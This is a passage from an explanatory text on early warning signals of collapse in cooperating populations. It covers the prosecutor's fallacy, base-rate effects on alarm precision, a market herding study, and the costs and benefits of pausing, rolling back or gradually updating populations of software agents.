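A warning method can look better than it is if researchers test it only on systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this with a mistake in a criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that fewer than 1 in 12 million people would match the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who did. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Several people in a large population may match a description, so the chance that a matching person is innocent can be much higher than the chance that a random innocent person matches.

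To show the same error with warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions. None was approaching a threshold, but 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, because a population that collapses by chance must take many steps in the same direction in quick succession, which raises both statistics. Someone who examined only the 266 collapses would mistake these increases for evidence of an approaching threshold.

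Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records. They found no sign of an approach in any of them, though they warn that such methods may also be subject to the bias.

The best protection against misleading signs is to include comparable populations that did not collapse. Incident reports rarely describe such populations, because people usually write reports after something has gone wrong. With software agents, an operator can create these populations by running copies of a population under constant conditions.

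### When collapses are rare

If collapses are rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false. Suppose a population's record is divided into 1,000 time windows, 20 of which precede a collapse, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those 20 windows and 10% of the other 980. It will give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

| | Collapse follows | No collapse follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
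| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct. For half to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. If two signals had independent errors, requiring both to raise an alarm would make about 57% of alarms correct, but the operator would detect only 64% of collapses. In practice, two statistics from the same record will often be wrong together.

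An alarm still raises the estimated risk of collapse from 2% to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%.

Overall accuracy would hide this, because the alarm is right in 90% of windows and a monitor that never went off would be right in 98%. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend *informedness* instead, which is the share of collapses detected plus the share of safe windows without an alarm, minus 1. This is 0.7 for the alarm and 0 for the silent monitor. Informedness doesn't depend on how rare collapses are, so it is useful for comparing methods. For the same reason, an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms will be correct.

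A forecast should have a deadline. Nobody can disprove a prediction that cooperation will collapse eventually, but they can test whether it collapses within the next 10,000 updates. A short deadline also limits how far the forecaster has to extrapolate. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes several ways extrapolation can fail, for example when conditions reverse direction or the system is still too far from the threshold for the usual scaling laws to apply.

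### A test on herding investors

In *The Physics of Price Discovery*, Kang (2026) tested warning signals on people who influence one another. The study covers 1,259 trading days on the Korean stock market, during which individual investors sometimes bought or sold in large waves. Kang combined the variance and autocorrelation of their trading over the previous 20 days into a score meant to predict when trades by institutions would stop moving prices in the expected direction. This happened 163 times.

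| Days ahead | Area under the ROC curve | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.504 | 45% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.510 | 68% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.560 | 88% | 100% |

The areas under the curve are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, despite the high figures in the last two columns. The alarm thresholds were so far below the average score that the alarm must have been on almost all the time. An alarm that was always on would detect every event. If the 163 events were spread randomly over the period, it would also be correct about 50%, 75% and 94% of the time at the three horizons, slightly more often than Kang's alarm.

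Kang suggests that herding starts too suddenly for slowing down to appear. One estimate in the study, that each wave of trading set off an average of 1.09 more, supports this. But when Kang repeatedly resampled the data, the average estimate was only 0.41, so the explanation is uncertain. The traders were also people, not AI agents, and the study did not measure cooperation. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that these signals will work wherever agents influence one another.

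### What an imperfect warning is worth

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth following. In the example with 1,000 windows, suppose that pausing the agents always prevents a coming collapse. Responding to every alarm takes 114 pauses and prevents 16 collapses, which is worthwhile if a collapse does more harm than about 7 pauses. Pausing in every window would prevent the other four collapses but take 886 more pauses. Those extra pauses are worthwhile only if a collapse does more harm than about 220 pauses. If a pause works only half the time, both figures double.

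The alarm is therefore most useful when a collapse does much more harm than a pause, but not so much that constant precautions make sense. Collapses are often harmful because cooperation may not return when the old conditions do. Proverbio and colleagues make a similar argument for beekeepers, who might benefit from an unreliable alert if it came a month early and allowed preventive treatment.

Unlike a beekeeper, an operator of software agents can restore a saved copy of the whole population. This makes a collapse less harmful and so weakens the case for responding to every alarm. But a rollback can't undo completed trades, sent messages or damage outside the system. It also fails if the conditions that caused the collapse remain. In the stag hunt, cooperation would collapse again if the operator restored the cooperators without lowering the exploration rate from 0.33.

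Updating only a small share of agents at a time can prevent some of the sudden changes that give no warning. In the worked example with a steep response curve, cooperation ended once about 9% of agents always defected. If a new version of the agents turned out to always defect, replacing all agents at once would end cooperation, but replacing 5% and waiting would reveal the problem while most of the population kept cooperating. This also slows the rollout of harmless updates.

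All of these measures help less when the operator is slow to act. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that the time needed to decide and act reduces the useful warning time. Automatic pauses could shorten this delay, but every false alarm would also trigger one.

Cooperation can still recover after the threshold is crossed if the operator reverses the change soon enough. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a *safe overshoot*. Suppose the exploration rate in the stag hunt jumps from 0.30 to 0.33, with a learning rate of 0.01. The jump is too sudden for slowing down to give a warning. According to the learning equation, cooperation then falls from 94% to 90% in about 400 updates, but takes more than 1,000 further updates to reach 81.5%. If the operator notices the decline and returns the exploration rate to 0.30 before cooperation reaches 81.5%, it recovers without a rollback.
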